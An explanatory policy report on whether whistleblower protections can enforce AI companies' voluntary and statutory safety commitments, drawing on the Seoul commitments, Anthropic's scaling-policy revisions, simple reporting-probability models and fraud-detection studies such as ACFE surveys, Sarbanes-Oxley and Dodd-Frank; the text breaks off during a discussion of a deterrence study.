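# Whistleblower protections as the enforcement mechanism for AI companies' safety commitments

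## What have AI companies promised, and who can see whether they keep it?

The companies that build the strongest AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and hold them back if the risks are too great. Nearly all of that work happens inside the companies. If one of them skipped a test or ignored a result, its own staff would be the most likely to know. Whether they spoke up would depend partly on whistleblower protections, which are laws that forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger.

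A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI company about the testing, security, release or oversight of its models, whether or not it is legally binding. The best-known ones come from a 2023 White House initiative, a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and companies' own policies.

### The main sets of promises

The Biden White House secured eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learn about risks with each other and with governments. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. A thief who copied the weights would have the model. The other five commitments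 cover rewards for outsiders who find flaws, marks that identify AI-made images and sound, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House are loosely worded. For instance, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the text contains no test of whether they have done so. No one created a mechanism to monitor the commitments either, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key design flaw.

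In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the large American developers, along with Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu of China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the British government's page on the agreement, records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, to set thresholds beyond which a risk is unacceptable, and to be open about how they do both. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the pledge and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

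The companies' own policies go into far more detail. A company's safety framework sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The core of a typical framework is an if-then rule. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the weights.

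Frameworks began as voluntary documents. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it or face fines, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that begin to take effect in 2027. The California law lists the topics a framework must cover, but each company decides most of what it promises on them.

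In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that nuclear power is a harsh standard for such a young field. Their findings on wording matter more for enforcement. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a drastic step such as a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and they set thresholds with words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders have difficulty determining whether a company has kept such a promise. Insiders would have the same difficulty, because an engineer could watch the whole process and still be unable to point to a sentence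 that the company had broken.

### Who can check which promise

When a company promises to publish a report with each new model, anyone can check whether it has. When it promises something to an outside body, that body can tell whether the promise was kept without a source inside the company. For example, four developers agreed at a British summit in 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

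Promises about the most severe risks mostly concern work that only staff see.

| What the company promises | Who can see whether it did so |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a new model's abilities and limits | Anyone |
| Pay outsiders who find flaws in its models | Anyone, from the programme's published terms |
| Give a government institute access before release | The company and the institute |
| Run a full set of danger tests, on schedule | The staff who run them; outsiders read the company's summary |
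| Add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | The staff who interpret the results and build the safeguards |
| Restrict access to model weights | Security staff and the engineers who work with the weights |
| Stop training if safeguards are inadequate | Staff only, until the company releases or announces something |

Anthropic has disclosed breaches that nobody outside the company could have found. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its framework and reported several lapses on its policy's update page, which Anthropic (2026) still maintains. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. In one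 field, the tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy described. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right. But readers of its public reports could not have discovered the late tests or the missing techniques until the company chose to describe them.

Security is even harder for outsiders to judge. A company can describe its security measures in general terms, but it has a legitimate reason to withhold the details. If the measures are weak, the public may find out only when someone steals the model weights, if at all.

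### Grading companies from the outside

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check the White House commitments without inside access. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an extract from the original text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

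The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Some of the higher marks are inflated. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made images and sound, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either and received most of those points by default.

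The weakest area was the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir is listed in one place among 11 companies with no points and in another with full marks. Both averages are poor, but they are hard to interpret because a zero can mean that a company had weak security or that it had good security and did not disclose it.

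That ambiguity affects all the scores. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did, and the researchers say that a company may have kept its word without leaving any public evidence. A company can also earn the point by describing a careful procedure on its website, even if its staff skip the procedure in a busy week before a launch. The scores are best read as a measure of how much companies disclose. That is useful, since a company that discloses nothing has failed to show that it kept its word, but readers can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI keeps its promises better than Apple does.

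### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can change even a precise promise after making it. In a small example, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six in the same update in which it admitted missing the three-month deadline. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed and lower-quality testing, which is a sensible reason. But the change also meant that a four-month gap between tests, which would have missed the deadline in September 2024, met it in November.

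Anthropic revised its framework much more heavily on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the original commitment to pause, under which the company would stop developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were released before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards that later levels might require, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company.

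These reasons rested on the argument that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold would trigger a costly pause, a company has a motive to decide that it has not crossed it.

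Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a risk report every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards and still promises to delay a highly capable model in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

Critics replied that people had relied on the old promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the company had broken its word in a way that would make it harder to build trust later, both between companies and with governments. In the same post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon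 it, but argued that a company that breaks promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly before any pause came due.

It is unclear whether the promise was ever binding. The second version of the framework included an escape clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but came to see it more favourably, because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it will not honour. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

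Even if the competition argument is right and the old promise was a mistake, removing it took away the simplest complaint a researcher could make. Before February 2026, a researcher who saw Anthropic proceed without the safeguards its policy called for could have shown that the company was breaking a published promise, subject to the escape clause. Afterwards, the same conduct could be consistent with the policy. The researcher might still report that a risk report was false, or that the situation was dangerous in itself. The law offers only partial help. Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for its statutory duties, so a promise that appears only in the better-known policy may not be backed by any statute.

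Anthropic's board must approve each change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company publishes the new text with a log of changes. Stelling and colleagues found commitments in the industry that had weakened over time without clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot easily tell an honest adjustment from a retreat when a company keeps no such log. Anthropic's log records a recent change in who can read its full risk reports. The company had promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, guarantees them to at least 200 employees. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information, which are reasonable concerns, but the guarantee now covers fewer of the people who could notice if the public version left out something important.

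### Why the checking falls to employees

A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Retaliation is any punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. Suppose an engineer learns that colleagues cut short a test that the company's framework requires, and tells the state attorney general. The engineer is a whistleblower, but whether the report is a protected disclosure depends on the law, which may cover only some workers, subjects and recipients.

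Governments do now receive information directly. California requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents and to submit regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the companies write these documents themselves, and officials have little to compare them with. Current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter in June 2024, less than two weeks after the Seoul summit. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their protections work, with only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI answered that it already had an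 anonymous hotline for staff and a safety committee that included board members, but both of these take concerns to the company's own leadership.

In principle, inspectors could check whether AI companies keep their safety commitments. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but only from January 2028. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, and that a White House accord of September 2026 encourages the rest of the industry to take similar steps. At a company without such evaluators, an official who wants to know whether a promised test took place can ask the company and hope that an employee will speak up if the answer is false.

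## How does an employee's report turn into enforcement?

An employee's report leads to a penalty only if several people act in turn. Someone inside the company has to see the breach, recognise it as one and tell managers. If the managers do nothing, someone has to take the report to a person outside the company who understands it and has the power to act. That person then has to impose a sanction, such as a fine. The company avoids a penalty if any step fails, and laws against retaliation help with only some of the steps.

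### The steps from breach to sanction

Suppose a company's safety framework requires a full set of tests for biological-weapons risks before each release. A week before a launch, a manager tells the team to run half of the tests and write up the results as though they had run them all. The engineers who ran the tests know what happened, and whoever drafted the report probably does too, but most of the company's staff don't.

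Those who know what happened must then decide whether it counts as a breach. That can be hard when the company's safety framework is vague, and even a clear breach of company policy may be legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a company could release a model without following its own safety protocol and break no existing law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose routine tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to launch, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this would be illegal. They wrote in mid-2025, before California's SB 53 took effect, so an engineer may now have a rule to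 cite, provided the framework is clear.

The engineer might first try a manager or an internal channel. Stelling and colleagues noted that Microsoft's staff can report concerns about the company's framework anonymously and with a promise of protection from retaliation. An internal report can be the quickest remedy, because managers can run the missing tests, but they can also ignore it. According to Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997 about unsound forensic methods. Nothing changed until he exposed the problem in 1998, by which time innocent people had spent decades in prison.

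Whistleblowers often end up reporting to someone outside their organisation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. The sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it doesn't show how many reports fail inside the organisation.

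The outsider who receives a report must be able to use it. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) give equal importance to protecting whistleblowers and to having an agency with the power to act. They want that agency to have enough technical expertise to evaluate reports. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, regulators were prepared for a report because they had already noticed that the company's diesel cars polluted more than they should, and Volkswagen had given them false or incomplete explanations. In August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told them that the cars contained devices to cheat the tests. The company admitted it shortly afterwards, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models. An official who hears that an AI company skipped half of its biology tests may have no such background, and may not know which tests matter.

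Protection from retaliation helps with the two reporting steps by making an engineer more willing to tell a manager or an official what happened. It doesn't ensure that an employee sees the violation, clarify a vague promise, provide an agency with expert staff or increase a fine.

Even on the reporting steps, its effect depends on what happens later. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, sets this out in a mathematical model of Britain's health service. In the model, an employee reports only if the chance that managers will uphold the report is greater than

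(P + c) / (B + P)

where P is the punishment if they reject it, c is the personal cost of reporting in any event, and B is the benefit to the employee if they uphold it. Take made-up values of 9 for P, 1 for c and 10 for B. The employee needs to be at least 53% confident of success. If the law removes the punishment entirely, the required confidence falls to 10%. That is a large improvement, but an employee who sees only a 5% chance that anyone will act still stays silent.

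In at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubt that anyone would act. Ganz and Koch say the main deterrent to reporting is the belief that nothing will happen. A weak authority therefore wastes the reports it receives and discourages further ones.

### Detection, deterrence and a worked example

Detection means finding a breach that has already happened, while deterrence means preventing one because managers expect someone to find out. Deterrence is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible, and it can work without anyone making a report. But it depends on what managers believe about their staff and the authorities, and it has less effect on unintended breaches, such as a test that overran its deadline.

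A simple calculation connects the two. Suppose n people witness a breach and each independently reports it with probability q. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If ten witnesses each have a 5% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If the authority acts on 30% of the breaches reported to it, it punishes about 12% of all breaches. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of about $120,000 per breach. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative. Each row of the table changes one thing from the base case.

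| Change from the base case | Chance of at least one report | Chance of punishment | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12% | $120,000 |
| 3 witnesses instead of 10 | 14% | 4% | $43,000 |
| 20 witnesses instead of 10 | 64% | 19% | $192,000 |
| Each reports with probability 10% instead of 5% | 65% | 20% | $195,000 |
| Authority acts on 60% of reports instead of 30% | 40% | 24% | $241,000 |
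| Fine of $2 million instead of $1 million | 40% | 12% | $241,000 |
| Fine of $10 million instead of $1 million | 40% | 12% | $1.2 million |

Doubling the fine, or the share of reported breaches the authority punishes, doubles the company's expected cost. Doubling the number of witnesses, or their willingness to report, raises it by only about 60%, because a second report of the same breach adds nothing in this model. Even if every breach produced a report, the authority would punish only 30% of them, so better whistleblower protection can raise the expected cost from $120,000 to at most $300,000.

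Managers would weigh the expected penalty against what the company gains from the breach. If skipping the tests brings a launch forward by a week, the week is worth $10 million, and the chance of punishment is 12%, a fine would have to exceed about $83 million to make the breach unprofitable. Bad publicity and lost trust also discourage a breach. *Certified Safe* adds that a company needing a regulator's approval for each new model would have another reason to comply, since one penalty could slow its later approvals. California's law requires no such approval.

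Economists have found problems both with setting enormous fines and with telling officials to act on every report. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person who might commit abuse and several potential victims who might report it. When the punishment is very large relative to the gain from the crime, each victim's decision to report depends on whether the others will report too. Reports then carry little information, and the probability of crime is high. The result may not apply fully to engineers who witness a skipped test, since their position differs from that of abuse victims, but it is a reason to doubt that q stays fixed as the fine grows.

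A company can learn from an inspection that somebody talked. If inspectors arrive the morning after one of three engineers contacts them, the manager has a short list of suspects. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, show that an authority should not respond fully to the reports it receives. The later version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, explains that otherwise the wrongdoer can use the authority's reactions to target threats, and people stop reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest getting people to complain first and scaling up enforcement afterwards.

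False reports also weaken deterrence. Beri and Baker stress that the effect depends on how often false reports succeed, not on how many arrive. Suppose a company that keeps its promises still faces a 5% chance of a $1 million fine because of a false report. Its expected cost is $50,000, against $120,000 for a company that breaks them. Keeping its promises now saves the company an expected $70,000, a weaker incentive than in the original calculation. An authority that punishes more readily must therefore also be good at telling true reports from false ones.

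The 5% chance that a witness reports is the least certain number in the example. Grimes used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies can stay secret. Data from three real scandals gave estimates of the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, ranging from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000. Even at the highest rate, ten people would have only about a 1% chance of exposing a secret within five years. But Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that made exposure look unlikely. For the US government's PRISM surveillance programme, for instance, the calculation counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. All three secrets eventually came out, however, which could make the estimates too high. The true figure for AI companies could be well above or below 5%.

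### Why ten colleagues are not ten independent witnesses

The formula holds only if each witness decides independently. Ten engineers on one team share a manager, have probably signed similar contracts, and have heard the same account of why the tests were cut short. If one of them believes the cut was harmless or speaking up would end a career, the others may well believe it too.

A report becomes much less likely if the average chance of reporting stays at 5% but varies between teams. Suppose that in one team out of ten, people trust the reporting channel and each witness has a 50% chance of reporting, while in the other nine teams nobody ever reports. The first team almost certainly produces a report, so the chance that a team picked at random produces at least one falls from 40% to 10%. The expected cost of the $1 million fine falls from $120,000 to $30,000. Ten such colleagues are about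 as likely to produce a report as two independent witnesses. Adding more people to each team barely helps, because nine of the ten teams would still never report. If all ten colleagues always made the same choice, they would be no more likely to produce a report than one witness, and the expected cost would be $15,000.

Changing the conditions that employees share would help, for example through a new manager, a contract that plainly permits reports, or a channel that employees have seen work. A law could also do this if everyone on the team knows about it and believes in it, but it will do less if only the boldest engineer trusts it.

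In Ercole's model, silence also spreads because colleagues who confirm a report have to give evidence, which invites questions about their own conduct. If half the team helped write up the incomplete tests, each of them has something to lose by supporting the engineer who complained. In the FBI case, at least 26 of the 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony, so Whitehurst's colleagues had good reason to avoid an inquiry. Managers in the model judge a report partly by how many colleagues support it, so silence makes reports both rarer and less credible.

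Ercole's theory of hospitals implies that protecting the first person to report changes only that person's decision, so reports can increase while the number that managers uphold stays the same. Ercole concludes that governments should judge a whistleblower law by how many investigations confirm a problem rather than by how many complaints people make. The theory may be too pessimistic about laws that protect more than the first person to report. Ganz and Koch note that whistleblower laws usually also protect people who assist an investigation, which makes it less risky to support a colleague. Those people may still fear incriminating themselves, so Ercole proposes an amnesty modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess.

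Dependence between witnesses can also encourage reporting, because if each person is waiting for someone else to come forward, one credible report can prompt several more. The current and former employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 took the risk together, which made it harder to dismiss any of them as just one disgruntled person.

### Secrecy, automation and the number of witnesses

Grimes concluded that conspiracies last mainly because few people know about them, and much less because those people are unusually discreet. AI companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to model weights and sensitive test results, since doing so protects against theft and misuse, but it also reduces the number of potential witnesses. In the example, cutting the number of witnesses from ten to three reduces the chance of a report from 40% to 14%. The actual drop could be larger, because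 three people know that a manager could more easily work out which of them talked. If each became half as likely to report, the chance would drop to 7% and the expected cost of the fine to about $22,000.

Internal use of a model is especially easy to hide because customers never see it. *Certified Safe* describes a developer that secretly copies a newly trained model and lets its own engineers use it without the required approval. The proposal includes whistleblower protection as one defence against this, and rates unauthorised deployment among the hardest enforcement problems it considers. It also notes that companies are more likely to evade the rules when they are unlikely to be caught.

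AI may now be further reducing the number of people who know enough to report a violation. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found from the companies' own disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read roughly 50 of them. Senior people, such as chief executives and safety committees, still make the main decisions about training and release.

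Automation may reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, though this is an inference from these figures, not a finding. If agents run the tests, select the results and draft the report, a shortcut that ten engineers would once have noticed may be visible only to the two or three executives who approved it. Staff may also find it harder to recognise a breach in work they no longer follow closely. The review figures alone are weak evidence for this inference, because agents produce so much material that even a large team could read only a small fraction of it. But agents also leave detailed records, so one employee with access to the logs might be able to prove something that would previously have rested on memories of a meeting.

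### The case for and against relying on insiders

The best argument for relying on employees is that they know things no regulator does. Bullock and Arnold write that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks. For example, an engineer may know that the team ran a test on the wrong version of the model, while an inspector might only think to ask whether the test took place.

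Whistleblower protection also places little burden on companies. Under the kind of law Bullock and Arnold favour, a company complies by not punishing people who lawfully report wrongdoing, without having to file forms or wait for approval. This helps explain why such bills have won favourable reactions from Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy analyst Dean Ball, both of whom Bullock and Arnold describe as libertarian-minded. The law can't be so broad that it protects a disgruntled employee who gives trade secrets to a competitor, but legislators can prevent this by protecting only reports to suitable recipients.

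A ban on retaliation costs the state little to enact, but the state also has to pay people to read the reports, investigate them and discard the false ones. Without that funding, employees can report violations, but their reports won't lead to enforcement. Beri and Baker cite complaints that even the US financial regulator's well-known programme has too few staff to do this work.

Timing is a more serious weakness. An employee can report a breach only once it has happened or is under way. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the cases where they could establish an end date. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so hesitation probably explains only part of the delay. Three years is long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models. A fine by then can't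 recover stolen weights or undo an attack, though a report made in the week before a launch could still stop the release.

Enforcement that relies on employee reports is also haphazard. An auditor can check every promised test on a schedule, but an employee reports a breach only after happening to see it and deciding to take the risk. Two companies that break the same promise may therefore fare quite differently because an engineer at one was more willing to report it. An official can learn almost nothing from a lack of reports, since there may have been no breaches or the staff may have been afraid to report them.

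Reporting often harms the person who does it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and reporting damaged the careers of roughly half. These were famous cases, so the rates for ordinary whistleblowers may differ. AI companies already face similar allegations. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in June that a former xAI engineer had sued the company, saying it fired him for raising safety concerns.

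## How well has insider reporting worked in other industries?

AI companies have been making safety commitments for only a few years, so people who argue for whistleblower protections usually rely on evidence from fraud detection. Ganz and Koch, for example, call such protections "extremely effective" because they uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Both figures are close to the original data, but those data describe something narrower than this claim.

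### Where the 40% figure comes from

Ganz and Koch cite a 2018 law review article for the comparison. The numbers match those of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body that surveys fraud investigators every two years. In its 2016 report, ACFE attributed 39.1% of detected frauds to tips and 16.5% to internal audit, according to Meaden & Moore's *ACFE Report*. In the 2018 report, the figures were 40% and 15%.

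The proportions have barely changed since. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, tips exposed 43% of frauds, internal audits 15%, management reviews 13%, and external audits no more than 3%. The survey covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each case was the largest that one investigator had examined between January 2024 and September 2025.

Employees supplied only 55% of the tips in the 2026 edition. Customers supplied 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous (some tips fall into more than one group). Employees therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds, or at most 30% if every anonymous tip came from an employee. That is still more than internal audit found, but the gap is much smaller than in the popular comparison.

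The survey also counts only detected fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much goes undetected by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. About a fifth of large listed American companies had been Andersen clients, and journalists, investors and new auditors suddenly examined them far more closely than other companies. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them shows how much is normally missed. On that assumption, they estimated that only about a third of corporate fraud comes to light in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Even that is probably too high, since the extra scrutiny will have missed some fraud too.

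ACFE studies people who steal from or cheat their own employer, so the employer is the victim and usually wants to know. Among people who reported outside the formal channels, the largest group (32%) told their supervisor. An engineer at an AI company who reports that it skipped a safety test is accusing the employer itself, and may get a very different reception.

One of the survey's findings might still apply to AI companies. Organisations with a hotline or other formal channel caught fraud after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one. But organisations with hotlines probably have other good controls too, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

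### Who exposed fraud at large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied companies accused of misleading outsiders, which is closer to breaking a safety commitment. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept suits against American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and discarded those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases. Nearly all of them settled without an admission of wrongdoing, so they are alleged frauds.

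The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first prompted the exposure. They applied this test strictly, crediting the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* in the Enron case rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider the press called the whistleblower.

In 64 of the cases, the company's own governance exposed the fraud, typically after a change of management or a financial crisis. The other 152 break down roughly as follows.

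| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

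Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but about five in six came to light another way. The employees' true share may be higher, because if an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the table would list the case under journalists. But 17% of the 152 cases is only about 12% of all 216. If between a third and a half of fraud comes to light, employees exposed perhaps 4% to 6% of all fraud. This estimate is rough because the two studies by Dyck and colleagues define fraud differently, but it is far below 40%.

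Financial rewards made a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare employees are far more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that the difference remained when they allowed for how heavily the industry was regulated and how many layers of management it had. The awards didn't seem to attract more baseless suits, which were less common in healthcare. But the comparison rests on only 27 employees who exposed a fraud in the whole sample.

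Three of those people whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years. Most had no prospect of such a payment. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many told reporters that they wouldn't do it again. Of the 27, 37% had concealed their identity, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 45%.

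Outside auditors also had reasons to stay silent. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost that client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act barred listed companies from retaliating against employees who reported fraud against shareholders. It required their audit committees to provide a confidential, anonymous channel for concerns about accounting. It also made retaliating against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence a crime punishable by up to ten years in federal prison.

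The Department of Labor, which handles cases under the act, read the law narrowly, and over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) takes these figures from a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the provision. Many of the cases failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Large companies do much of their business through subsidiaries, so an accountant could discover fraud in figures that went into the parent company's accounts and still have no protection. Other cases may have failed because they were weak, but the total doesn't show how many.

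Congress closed this gap in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, which extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries and affiliates. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the protection also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. Employees of subsidiaries and affiliates had gone without clear protection for eight years, and employees of contractors for twelve.

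Even for those it covered, the original act may have done little to get employees to report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that employees' share of the externally exposed frauds fell from 18% before the act to 13% afterwards, while auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%. The smaller share doesn't prove that fewer employees spoke up, since auditors were finding more, and the data end only about two years after the act. But there is no sign of the surge that lawmakers presumably hoped for. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is a small reward for someone who then faces hostile colleagues and a stalled career, and is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

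Dodd-Frank added rewards, so a person whose information leads to a successful SEC action can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people. The awards were mostly for tips from earlier years, so these figures don't give a success rate, but anyone who reports in the hope of a payout is unlikely to get one.

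Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that the SEC's whistleblower programme often broke its own rules, kept much of its work secret and enriched law firms that had hired former SEC officials.

### Does the threat of a report deter fraud?

Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that managers decided against. Dodd-Frank's deterrent effect is even harder to measure because, as Berger and Lee explain, the law applied to all listed American companies at almost the same time, so there is no obvious group of unaffected companies for comparison.

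*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that already faced paid whistleblowers before the SEC's programme began in 2011 with companies that did not. Some states had their own versions of the False Claims Act, under which people could win awards for exposing accounting fraud at companies the state's pension fund had invested in. If awards deter fraud, the SEC's programme should have reduced it more at companies that had not faced paid whistleblowers before.

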